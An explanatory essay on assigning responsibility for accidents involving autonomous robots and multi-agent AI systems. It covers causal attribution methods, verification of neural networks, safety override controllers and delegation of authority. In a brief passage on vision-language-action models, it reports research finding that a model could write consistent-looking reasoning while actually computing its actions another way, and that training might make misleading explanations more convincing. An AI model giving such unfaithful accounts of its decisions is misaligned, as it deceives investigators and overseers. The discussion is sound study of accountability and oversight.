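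The result for the head of logistics needs a further check. Under Du and Chen's formal definition, a party is culpable if it broke a duty and one of its messages was part of a cause, even if the breach itself made no difference. The physiotherapy department might have approved the corridor again, so the overdue review may have changed nothing. The investigator should ask the department what it would have decided, and rerun the incident with the map that a review done on time would have produced.

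Du and Chen intend the report to inform human and legal judgement. They link it to a test lawyers already use, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The agent's command alone was sufficient to injure the porter, so it passes the test even though the supervisor's command was sufficient too. Du and Chen prove that, for the kinds of incident they study, the test and Audita identify the same causes.

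They also prove that insiders can manufacture an innocent party's involvement in a harm, but not its culpability.

### A test on teams of language models

Du and Chen first tested Audita on software, using a team of language models that solved school-level maths problems from the public GSM8K collection. One model planned, three solved the problem in parallel, one combined their answers and one checked the result. The researchers inserted faults common in such teams and produced three sets of 480 cases. They then compared the degrees of responsibility that each method assigned with the correct ones.

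| Method | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with duties and the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties only | 0.159 |

The version without an answer key, which is the one that could run in practice, had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for the language-model judge. Its error was also slightly lower than that of the version with the answers, though the difference is smaller than the variation between the three sets of cases. Access to the answers can increase the error because the program then labels a solver as responsible for a mistake it made while following all its duties, and such a solver is innocent under the researchers' definition of responsibility.

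Without its duties, Audita scored the same as the but-for approach, which removes one step at a time. Its improvement over that approach in this test therefore came from identifying who had broken a duty, and its finer theory of causation added no measurable benefit.

The comparison also disadvantages the judge. In 138 of the 145 incidents that ended badly, the correct attribution included both a solver and the model that combined the answers, because that model had a duty to catch such errors. The judge had to name a single culprit, so it was bound to be partly wrong almost every time. This is a fair criticism of asking for one culprit, but it does not show that a language model allowed to name several parties would do as badly. The judge was also Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. When the researchers ran the test with a much smaller model, the Shapley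 value had a lower error than Audita, 0.041 against 0.111.

Another result suggests that Audita's advantage comes from rerunning the software. On an existing collection of 184 logs that nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 41% of cases, while three kinds of language-model judge did so in 41% to 51%. A hospital that cannot rerun its robot's software should not expect much more from Audita than from a language model reading the log.

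### Simulated robot accidents

The other test used simulated robots. Du and Chen collected 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from US workplace safety agencies, and sorted them by causal pattern.

| Pattern | Records |
|---|---|
| One wrong command | 11 |
| A missing safeguard, such as a guard or a supervisor | 11 |
| A robot that starts unexpectedly during maintenance | 7 |
| A command cancelled or a protection defeated | 6 |
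| Several failures that were all necessary | 6 |
| An error passed along a chain | 1 |

Du and Chen built a benchmark called CulpaBench around these patterns. The two commands that injured the porter were each sufficient to cause the injury, but none of the 42 accidents had two such causes. Du and Chen took that pattern from legal and philosophical writing and included it because a method that grades responsibility should handle it, though it may be rare in practice.

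The simulated factory contains robots, commands and people. In the safety incidents, harm occurs when a robot comes within half a metre of a person. The researchers find the correct answer by rerunning the simulation without particular commands. They generated 300 incidents for each of five main structures.

| Structure | Audita | Language-model judge | Removing one command at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
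| Two sufficient commands | 0.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| The same messages, but one command had no effect | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.667 |
| A cancelled command, then a harmful one | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A stop that nobody sent | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| An error passed along a chain | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

The first two rows show most clearly why an investigator needs evidence of physical effects. The messages in these incidents are identical, and the only difference is whether a lock kept the second command from reaching the machine. A method that uses only the messages must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one. The cancelled command is an easier case than the supervisor's delayed one because the but-for test works. A halt had already cancelled the harmful command, so removing it prevents the accident.

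Du and Chen also generated 300 accidents that had no culprit because an outside event caused the harm. Audita identified no culprit in any of them. The language-model judges named one every time, although their instructions allowed "none" as an answer. This is perhaps the study's most worrying result for hospital staff, because an administrator could easily paste a log into a chatbot and ask who was at fault.

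In another 74 incidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had sent the required stop command. Audita identified only the party that should have sent it as responsible. The judges named an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the researchers listed the party that had failed to send the command as a candidate.

The score of exactly zero error in simulation shows that the software computes Audita's definition of responsibility correctly. It does not show that a court would agree with the definition, or that the method works on a physical robot. The simulation meets all the method's assumptions about exact replay, complete records and safe keys, and the correct answers come from the same definition, although a separate program calculates them. When the researchers deliberately kept 31% of the coordination out of the records, Audita failed to attribute some of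 the responsibility, 0.157 on their scale, but did not assign it to anyone else.

The computing time roughly doubles with each additional message that might be a cause. Checking eight messages took about a second, and checking fourteen took about a minute. At that rate, twenty would take a little over an hour, which is fast enough for an accident investigation.

### Duties decide the verdict

Du and Chen also held the facts of each incident constant and changed only the standard that defined the parties' duties. This reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases but left the degrees of responsibility unchanged. Whoever writes the duties therefore has more influence on the verdict than any detail of the causal calculation. If a hospital waits until after the fall to decide how often the head of logistics should have reviewed the map, it is in effect choosing whether to find her culpable.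 The duties should be fixed in the register beforehand, and every verdict should be recorded with the version used.

Even well-written duties have a limit, which Du and Chen prove as a theorem. Consider a standard for breach that uses only a party's recorded conduct and the messages the party had received. One might want it to do two things:

- clear everyone who complied with their duties
- catch every wrong output that led to harm

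No standard can meet both requirements if people or programs that comply with their duties sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the manufacturer tested the detector with people on crutches, reported its weaknesses and met every other duty, but the detector still missed this patient. The standard would have to clear the manufacturer's conduct to meet the first requirement and catch it to meet the second.

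The theorem also states that if such a standard cleared every correct answer and caught every wrong one, anyone could use it to check answers. In the detector's case, applying the standard would mean determining from the record whether a person was really in the corridor, which is the problem the detector failed to solve.

After an accident, an investigator can often prove more easily that the detector was wrong, because witnesses saw the patient fall. The two requirements still conflict, so somebody has to decide whether to hold a party liable for an error it made while following all the rules. The law sometimes does, as when it makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of negligence. The sensible course for the hospital is to leave honest errors out of findings of breach and settle in the contract who pays for them.

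### Questioning the decision program

Replay shows what the software would have done with one particular change to its inputs. An investigator may want to ask about thousands of possible changes at once. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2024), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool called soid for this purpose. They compare its use to the cross-examination of a witness, in which each answer suggests the next question. It supports three kinds:

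- *Did* the program do this, given the logged inputs?
- *Might* it have done something else for at least one input in a given range?
- *Would* it have done the same for every input in that range?

The tool traces every path the program could take for the chosen inputs and turns these paths into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then answers the question. It supplies an example if the answer to a "might" question is yes, and a counterexample if the answer to a "would" question is no.

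Judson and colleagues tested the tool on a simulated collision at a junction. The self-driving car did not have the right of way, but it seemed to have room to go because another car was signalling a right turn. The other car went straight and they collided. The researchers trained three versions of the driving software with different rewards. The standard version lost points heavily for crashes, the impatient version gained points only for speed, and the pathological version gained points for crashing. All three drove into the junction, and the standard and pathological versions could have produced the same explanation, that a crash was unlikely and moving brought the car closer to its goal.

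| Version | Might it have waited with a different turn signal? | Might it have waited if the other car's position had also varied? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes (8 seconds) | Yes (195 seconds) |
| Impatient | No (8 seconds) | No (139 seconds) |
| Pathological | No (8 seconds) | Yes (280 seconds) |

The times are how long the tool took to answer. The answers to the two questions distinguish the three versions, even though all three did the same thing in the actual collision. The distinction matters when deciding how severely to treat the company that released the car, because the law usually punishes deliberate harm more than carelessness.

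For the hospital robot, an investigator could ask whether the decision agent would have taken the detour for every possible delivery deadline. If so, time pressure did not matter, even if it is the reason recorded in the log. She could also ask whether some other waiting time behind the trolley would have kept the robot in the main corridor. If so, she would look next at whoever chose the 60-second setting.

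The tool examines the whole program, so it can also expose errors outside the part that makes the decision. In another example, a program estimated health risk from a person's height and weight. It expected metres and kilograms but received inches and pounds, so the body mass index it calculated was far too low. The decision rules were correct, so an investigator who examined only those rules would have found nothing wrong. The tool confirmed in four seconds that a different weight would have led to a high-risk result.

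The tool's answers are reliable only if the log and the code match what really ran, and the program must always give the same output for the same input. Ranges of decimal numbers, such as positions, slow the tool down considerably. As the longer version of the paper explains (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023), the tool has no model of the surroundings, so it shows only what the program would have decided to do and cannot predict how other people would have reacted. The investigator chooses the questions, decides when to stop and makes the final judgement.

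### Responsibility when chance plays a part

All these methods work best when an action has a definite result. On an icy road or a wet hospital floor, braking might not prevent a collision. Mu and Najib address this using the example of two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If both cars brake, the first fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They crash if neither stops, so if neither brakes, a crash is certain.

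Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash for each group of cars that sticks to its choice not to brake, while the others do their best to avoid one:

| Cars that stick to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

A car's Shapley value is the average amount by which its choice raises this probability, over all the orders in which the cars could join the group. For the first car, it is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. For the second, it is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.24. The first car bears more responsibility because its brakes would have been more likely to work. The two values sum to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that nobody could have avoided.

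Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, Shapley values are shares of a total, so they are better suited to an insurer who has to divide the bill. But they don't distinguish between two commands that were each sufficient to injure the porter and two that were both necessary. Each command's Shapley value is one half in both cases, whereas its degree of responsibility is one half in the first case and 1 in the second. The degrees are therefore more useful to an investigator who wants to know whether one party alone could have prevented the harm.

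Mu and Najib also define a logic for stating properties about responsibility, so that a model checker can test them before an accident happens. One such property is that, under the planned rules, the remote supervisor's degree of responsibility for a collision within the next ten steps is at most 0.3. If the check fails, the hospital knows that its rules make her more responsible than it intended, and it can change them.

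They prove that checking such formulas is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The running time can still grow exponentially. Their algorithm considers every group of other parties, so with 20 parties it must check about half a million groups to find one party's degree. A hospital's handful of owners would be manageable. Supplying the probabilities, such as how often the supervisor stops the robot in time, is harder and requires trials with real staff and a real robot.

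## When a decision rests on a learned component

A patient sits in a low armchair in a hospital corridor with a blanket over her knees. A robot's vision system classifies her and the chair together as furniture. The approved rules require the robot to slow down and leave a metre of space for a person, but allow it to pass furniture at normal speed with 15 centimetres to spare. The robot passes her as it would furniture and runs over her foot as she stretches her leg.

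Every step in the record has an owner. The manufacturer's safety director approved the passing rule and version 3.8 of the detector, and the head of logistics approved the corridor. The decision agent obeyed its rules, and the proof about it still holds because it covers only what the agent does given its beliefs. An auditor could check the whole chain, find nothing missing, and still be unable to tell the patient why the software classified her as a chair or who could have prevented it.

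*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* points out that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted, as well as what it did. A car that speeds because it has a false belief about the limit is different from one that speeds because it believes this is the best way to avoid an accident. Certifiers can answer this kind of question from the robot's log, which shows that the robot had a false belief and did not knowingly take a risk. But the belief came from a network whose numbers were adjusted by training and not written by anyone, so there is no rule to look up.

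### Three claims that need different evidence

A manufacturer that calls the error "attributable" could mean any of three things:

- This version of the model produced the output.
- The manufacturer built and released the model under an approved process.
- A named person could have foreseen the output.

Engineers can prove which version produced an output. The log contains the camera image and a hash of the model file, so an investigator can replay the classification, though rounding may change the result slightly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same input could give different outputs on different hardware. For the next edition of this yearly competition for programs that prove properties of neural networks, the organisers fixed the software versions used for checking and did not penalise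 output discrepancies of up to 0.0001 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Differences this small matter to the hospital only if the detector's score was very close to the threshold, but the log should still name the hardware and software library.

An auditor can check the process. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes one called AMLAS, whose six stages of safety work run alongside the development of a learned component. It applies to components that learn from labelled examples before delivery, and engineers may return to an earlier stage because of what they find in a later one. The auditor can ask for the documents from each stage and the names on them. But the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness,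 so a detector could meet a requirement to detect 99% of people within five metres and still miss this patient.

Foresight is much harder to establish. If the manufacturer tested the detector on 500 images of seated people and it missed 10, the safety director could foresee that the robot would miss about one seated patient in fifty, but not that it would miss this one. If the test included no seated people, she could foresee even less, though she could have asked the manufacturer to include them.

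Even if the detector recognises all of 300 independently chosen seated people, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a robot that passes 50 seated patients a day would miss one every two days on average.

It is reasonable to hold people to a known error rate for a class of situations, and to ask whether they should have thought of that class, but usually not to expect them to have foreseen a single output.

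### What people decided before the robot arrived

Nobody chose to classify the patient as furniture, but people made many choices that affected how likely this was. The posts below are invented.

| Choice | Who can answer | Question after the accident | How to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Manufacturer's head of data | How many images showed people in armchairs or under blankets? | Count them; retrain with more |
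| Labels | Author of the labelling guide | Did labellers mark a person in a chair as a person, a chair or both? | Label a sample again and compare |
| Threshold | Manufacturer's head of perception | Why did the detector need a score of 0.50 to report a person? | Rerun the tests with other thresholds |
| Operating limits | Manufacturer's safety director | Did the limits allow corridors where patients sit and wait? | Compare the limits with the hospital's map |
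| Release | Manufacturer's safety director | What did she know about misses among seated people? | Read the test report she signed |

The safety director remains the accountable owner of the register row for slowing down, and the other people have duties under it. The head of logistics also has a duty to keep the robot within the operating limits.

The threshold is the easiest choice to examine. Suppose the detector gave the patient a "person" score of 0.38. With a threshold of 0.35, the robot would have slowed for her, but also for many empty armchairs. An investigator can rerun the test images at the original threshold and at 0.35, count the missed people and false alarms at each, and ask the head of perception why he accepted the original balance.

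Finding out whether better data would have prevented the error is harder, because the investigator has to train the detector again. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two detectors trained on the same images may disagree about this patient. The investigator would therefore need to train several detectors with more images of seated people and several without. If nine out of ten recognise the patient with the extra images, and only three out of ten do without them, the choice of data probably mattered. This would not prove that the data caused the error in version 3.8, but it would partly answer the patient's question about who could have made the accident less likely.

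### What a proof about a neural network covers

Engineers can also prove some things about the network itself. The most common property is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the answer. For an image *x* of a person, it could be:

`for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i: person(x′) > furniture(x′)`

Here `ε` is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and `person` and `furniture` are the network's scores.

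The main method is to calculate bounds. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. A verifier passes such bounds from layer to layer. If the lower bound on the "person" score minus the "furniture" score is above zero at the end, the verifier has proved the property.

Simple bounds quickly become too loose. If two neurons both output *a*, their difference is always zero, but the bounds alone allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The best verifiers therefore use linear formulas to track how each neuron depends on earlier ones. If the result is still inconclusive, they use *branch and bound*. Many neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, so the verifier picks one whose input could have either sign and examines the two cases separately. Each case has tighter bounds, but *n* such neurons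 can produce 2ⁿ cases. Other verifiers enclose all possible outputs in a geometric shape or, for small networks, use a general optimisation program.

The 2026 competition shows how far these methods reach. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by either a proof or a counterexample. Its results on five image benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Changes covered | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
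|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | From one to all of 150,528 input values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor robot's camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera moves of about 0.01 mm, or tiny rotations | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | Small ranges of distance and surroundings | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Simplified object detector | Much smaller than the original | Small changes to the image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
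| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Each pixel by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The largest network had 138 million parameters, the same as in 2025. Vision transformers, a type of network used in many current vision systems, were much harder to verify despite having fewer than 80,000 parameters, so size is not the only obstacle. α,β-CROWN showed no sign of progress on them, proving 125 of 200 transformer problems in 2025 and 123 in 2026.

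The ranges are also very small. A change of 1/255 is one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. A robot moving at one metre per second travels 0.01 millimetres in a hundred-thousandth of a second, so a proof for the indoor camera covers almost none of its journey. The six counterexamples do not necessarily show that such a movement would cause the robot to make an error, because the benchmark lets each pixel vary separately within the limits the movement produces, and so includes images no camera would take.

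Larger proven ranges reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be provable, using a standard collection of small photographs. For changes of 2/255, one network classified 83.54% of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.04%. For changes of 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.19% correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 35.49%. A hospital that insisted on larger proven ranges might get a detector that misses more patients.

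Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This could be a major advance or a bug, and it is impossible to tell which from this benchmark because its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, came second overall with no recorded errors. The organisers eventually want a separate program to be able to check every claimed proof, and a hospital should ask for the same.

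### Why no such proof says "recognises a patient"

Local robustness means that the answer stays the same under small changes to the input, even if that answer is wrong. If engineers had checked the image of the patient in the armchair, they might have produced a valid proof that the detector classifies her as furniture under every small change of brightness.

Proving that the detector recognises patients would require a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a patient. Nobody has such a formula, and a program that could evaluate one would itself be a perfect detector, so the learned detector would be unnecessary.

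Some neural networks do not have this problem. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and engineers can write meaningful requirements about their five inputs because each is a quantity that describes the aircraft's situation. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in 2025, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Requirements for the hospital's detector are harder to write because its inputs are pixels, and no single pixel shows whether something is a patient.

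One way around this is to add a second network that generates images. In the benchmark with a vehicle ahead, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the scene. Another network then uses the picture to estimate the distance. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator, a property people care about. More than half of these checks produced a counterexample.

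A manufacturer could build a similar generator for seated patients, with inputs for posture, lighting and blankets. The proof would cover every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges. But if the generator never learned to produce images of a patient slumped under a blanket, the proof would not cover that case, and someone would also have to be accountable for the generator.

### Models that go straight from image to movement

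The hospital's detector only reports "person" or "furniture", and a separate program decides what to do. A *vision-language-action model* combines these steps. It receives camera images and an instruction such as "take this to Ward 6", and outputs a sequence of movements.

With such a model, much of the decision register would have nothing to refer to. The robot might still slow down, wait or take a detour, but no identifiable part of the software would choose among them. Nobody could attach an owner's limits to that choice or prove that the robot respects them. These models also typically have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition.

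Some learned components write out their reasoning before the robot moves, for example "a chair is on the left, so keep right". If the movement depended on this text, it could serve as the missing decision node. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for the mismatch between a model's written plan and the physical outcome of its movements.

A plan that matches the robot's movement is not enough to show that the plan produced it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model selects its action. A test for the second kind is to overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right" in the plan. The car should then turn right, and the camera image should not be able to restore the original choice by another route.

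Researchers tested a driving model on 200 scenes before and after training that rewarded better driving. An annotator judged whether the model's stated reasoning fitted each scene. After training, the model often drove more accurately even when its reasoning had not improved or had become worse. The sample is small and the researchers call the link between reasoning and driving accuracy inconclusive, but the result gives little support for treating the stated reasoning as an account of the decision.

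Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic to score whether a model's reasoning fits the scene, its steps fit each other, and the movement fits the reasoning. Rewarding a model for high scores improved its consistency and made it respond better to artificially edited rare scenes. However, the researchers point out that a model could write perfectly consistent reasons while computing its movements in another way. Such training could also make misleading reasons more convincing to an investigator.

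Two experiments on DeepThinkVLA appear to conflict. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers gave the model a corrupted instruction in simulation but replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it had written for the correct instruction. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corruption. In an example from *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), the model wrongly stated that the robot was already holding an object, and correcting the statement barely changed the robot's movements.

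A plausible explanation is that the text matters most when it contains information the camera cannot supply. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* found that corrupting the reasoning did the most damage in tasks where language alone determined the goal. The image shows whether the gripper is holding something, so the model may rely on the image regardless of the text. If that is right, investigators should put the least trust in statements like "furniture ahead", which describe what the camera can already see. The evidence is still thin because one side of it is a single example.

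Researchers can also look inside a model for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to a concept such as "chair". These need the same test as written reasons. If a "chair" feature was active when the robot approached the patient, the investigator should suppress it and see whether the movement changes. If it does, that would explain more than the written reasons do, but it would still show only that the network responded to the chair. She would have to go back to the training images and labels to find anyone accountable for that response.

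Testing the model on edited images is safer for the hospital than relying on the model's written explanation. An investigator can remove the blanket or the chair from the logged picture, run the model again and see which change makes it give the patient more room. This works even if the model writes no explanation, but the investigator has to guess which changes to try.

### A safety controller that can overrule the model

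Since nobody can prove that the detector will recognise every patient, the hospital can try to make the detector's mistakes less dangerous. The manufacturer could add a small controller that limits the robot's speed near any object, using distances from a laser scanner instead of the detector's classification. Like the nuclear inspection robot's safety agent, this controller would have few enough rules for engineers to verify.

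The distance a robot needs to stop is:

`d = v·t + v² / (2a)`

Here `v` is the robot's speed, `t` the reaction time and `a` the braking rate. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, a robot needs 70 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second and about 11 centimetres from 0.3 metres per second. If the controller had enforced the lower speed within a metre of any object, the robot could have stopped for the patient's foot unless the foot appeared less than 11 centimetres ahead.

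This also makes attribution easier. Nobody can say exactly why the network made its error, but the safety director can explain why she allowed a fast, close pass by anything labeled "furniture". The same arrangement would give a vision-language-action model one explicit decision node, where the controller allows or blocks a movement.

Deliveries would be slower, with twenty metres of corridor lined with chairs taking 67 seconds instead of 20. The controller also depends on its own sensor, and a scanner that sweeps at one height may miss a foot below it. It also cannot prevent harms unrelated to distance, such as unlocking a drawer for the wrong person. It therefore makes sense to combine several kinds of evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater inspection vehicle whose developers verified the networks that interpret its sonar images, but also used simulation, fault handling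 and monitoring during operation.

### Handing over when the model is unsure

At a "person" score of 0.38, the robot could also have stopped and shown the supervisor the image. She would probably have recognised the patient at once.

This works only if the model's scores indicate uncertainty when it is wrong. If it had scored the patient at 0.02, the robot would have driven on without referring the decision to anyone. A score of 0.38 also doesn't necessarily mean a 38% chance that the object is a person, so the manufacturer has to check the scores against real outcomes, preferably with images from this hospital.

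*Conformal prediction* is a more careful way to set the threshold. Engineers collect images with known answers and choose a threshold that keeps the expected share of missed people below, say, 1%. The guarantee holds on average, if the new images come from the same kind of situations, so the miss rate may still be high for a small group. If 2% of the people the robot meets are seated patients, the detector could miss 30% of them and add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The hospital should ask for separate figures for seated patients, wheelchair users and people on crutches.

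Handing decisions to the supervisor also creates work for her. Suppose each of her six robots passes 60 objects an hour and the detector is unsure about 5% of them. She would receive 18 requests an hour, about one every three minutes, on top of her other alerts. After a few hundred requests about empty armchairs, she might well approve the next one too quickly, and the record would show a human decision. To avoid making her a moral crumple zone, the robot must wait safely until she answers, and the manufacturer must remain accountable for how often the robot sends requests and what she can see.

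### Making whoever releases the model answer for it

These measures reduce the number of accidents, but there will still be some in which everyone did their job and the detector was wrong. Du and Chen's theorem implies that a standard that clears everyone who met their duties will hold no one responsible for these errors, so the contract has to specify who answers for them. Under *strict responsibility*, whoever released the model answers for them, even if they were not at fault.

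One objection is that this assigns blame without explaining the error. The patient learns only the manufacturer's name, which is already on the robot. The safety director may have tested the detector on thousands of seated people and had no way to foresee this error. If the company simply pays, nobody has to find out what went wrong, and the same detector will be in use in the corridor the next day.

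The objection is right that blame still requires fault, so strict responsibility should only oblige the company to compensate the patient and account for the release. There is good reason to put this burden on the company that releases the model, since it could have withheld the model, restricted it to corridors without seating or added a safety controller. It also has the training data and test results, so it is in the best position to find the cause of an accident, and it has more reason to look if it pays for every one.

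But the manufacturer may find it cheaper to pay than to investigate, so the incentive is not enough. The contract should also require it to investigate each harmful error within a fixed time. It would have to reproduce the output, measure how often the detector makes the same mistake with similar patients, and examine the data, labels and threshold. The safety director may never be able to explain why the detector mistook this patient for a chair, but she would know how often it makes that mistake. She would then have to decide, in writing, whether version 3.8 may continue to operate near seated patients.

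## When decisions are made at runtime

Everything the safety director signed, the decision graph and the proofs all concern the robot as it was on the day she approved it. Once the robot is in service, the hospital changes around it. Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between engineers' design-time models and the real world. The way the robot makes decisions can change too. It may then take steps that are not in the graph, and the hospital can't learn about them by searching every path in the old graph.

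### Four ways the graph goes out of date

The manufacturer might add a language model that writes a plan whenever none of the decision agent's plans applies. Suppose the service lift fails while the robot is carrying antibiotics, and the model writes a plan for the robot to drive to reception, unlock the drawer and ask a porter to carry the medicines upstairs. The robot can already do each of these things, but nobody has considered them in this order. The model-checking results no longer hold, because they covered a fixed set of plans, both in the graph and in the agent's code. The register's last row, which makes the robot stop and call for help when no other row applies, also has no effect if the language model writes a plan first.

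Robots can also pass tasks to each other. For example, robot 2 runs low on battery and hands its delivery to robot 5, along with permission to use the physiotherapy corridor. Robot 5 still has version 3.7 of the detector, which the safety director never approved for that corridor. The graph contained only one robot and one detector version, so its check that an authorisation precedes every action does not cover permissions passed between robots.

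A remote helper who gives advice during a task causes a subtler problem. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that helpers for its driverless taxis answer requests from the cars instead of monitoring them continuously, and that a car's software can use or reject the advice. Helpers may also propose a path, which the software evaluates while remaining in control (Waymo, 2024). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that some US staff can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph, though Waymo has never used this outside training.

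In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. It also cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a helper and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

A proof about the decision agent remains valid when the robot takes such advice, because the agent still acts correctly on its beliefs. But engineers had traced each belief to a module with an owner, and that tracing is incomplete now that a person's answer can set a belief. The hospital's supervisor has no legal power to choose a route, but her reply to "is the corridor clear?" could determine the route. If her reply is wrong, she can say that the software could have rejected it, and the manufacturer can say that the software relied on her. The register therefore needs a row for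 each question a helper may answer. Each row should name one owner for how the software uses the replies and give the helper a separate duty to answer accurately.

Updates invalidate the most earlier verification, because the proofs, the measured error rates and the owner's understanding all apply to only one version. An update may also fail to do what its developers intended. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the US vehicle safety regulator is examining whether a Waymo update from late 2025 worked. The update was meant to keep the cars from driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the known violations happened after Waymo announced that the fix was in place.

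Before an update, the manufacturer can replay the past month's logged decisions through the new version and list those that change. If 40 of 9,000 decisions change, the owners can read all 40. The replay doesn't show the consequences of those changes, because a robot that had turned left instead of right would have met different people afterwards.

Software that keeps learning in service is in effect updated after every trip, and nobody approves the result. It is better for the robot to collect data while the manufacturer trains a copy elsewhere and releases it under a new version number. If the robot must learn on board, it should save its parameters before each trip so that an investigator can at least rerun the software used on that trip. Matthias was concerned with machines that learn in service, and saving a copy does not give anyone control over what such a machine has learned.

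### Limits that apply to every plan

The most reliable remedy is to check each command against fixed limits, whatever the plan. The hospital and the manufacturer approve an envelope, which lists what the robot may do, where, when and how fast, and a small program refuses any command outside it. The limits therefore hold even for plans that nobody foresaw. An override controller can similarly limit a neural network that nobody can fully verify.

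In the case of the broken lift, the envelope might allow drawers to open only on the receiving ward. The robot drives to reception, but the program does not unlock the drawer, so the plan fails. The antibiotics are late, which is a drawback of this method. The chief pharmacist can widen the envelope for future lift failures, but she should do so in a new version of the document rather than in a hurried reply to a waiting robot.

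The register lists an owner for each limit. The owner can explain why the hospital allowed an action, even if nobody can explain the plan that led to it.

The envelope still has two weaknesses. Refusing a command can be dangerous, so the envelope has to include a fallback that the robot can always carry out. Several of the companies that answered Markey's office have their cars pull over if they cannot reach a helper in time, which assumes that the cars can pull over safely without one. The envelope can also fail to prevent harm from a combination of permitted actions. For example, one robot may wait beside the lift while another waits beside the stairs, and together they block the way out.

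### Checking a plan before the robot follows it

A program can catch some of these combinations by treating each new plan as a small decision graph and running the same search for unauthorised actions that engineers ran on the original graph. A plan with a dozen steps and a few branches for failures is small enough to search in negligible time. The plan to involve the porter would fail this check before the robot left the lift, because no row of the register authorises handing medicines to a porter.

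For this to work, the planner has to produce plans in a formal language with a fixed list of actions, each linked in advance to a register row. If the language model could choose the row itself, it might label "give the medicines to a porter" as an ordinary delivery. The checker also needs a list of what can go wrong at each step, because a plan that leaves out the branch for a failed delivery will look safer than it is.

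Plan checks are weaker than an envelope because they rely on a forecast. A plan to cross the physiotherapy corridor may pass at 1:50, but if the robot waits ten minutes for a door, the corridor will have closed at 2:00. The program that enforces the envelope would still block the command then, so the hospital needs both the plan check and the envelope.

### Delegations with an issuer, a scope and an expiry

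Tasks that move between robots should carry their authority with them. This delegation, again invented, would have stopped robot 5:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Head of logistics, under detour procedure version 5 |
| Holder | Robot 2 |
| Scope | Deliveries to Ward 6 through corridors on map 31, with detector 3.8 |
| Expiry | 14:00 |
| Transfer | Once, to another hospital robot that meets the same conditions |

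A robot can delegate only authority it has received, so each new delegation must stay within the scope of the previous one and expire no later. Every chain therefore starts with a person or an approved procedure, however many robots the task passes through. Drawers and doors need separate delegations from their owners, because the head of logistics cannot authorise the use of things she does not own.

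Short expiry times help when a robot loses its connection. If the head of logistics withdraws permission to use a corridor while the robot is offline in the basement, the robot will not receive her order, but with a ten-minute delegation it can act on the old permission for at most ten minutes.

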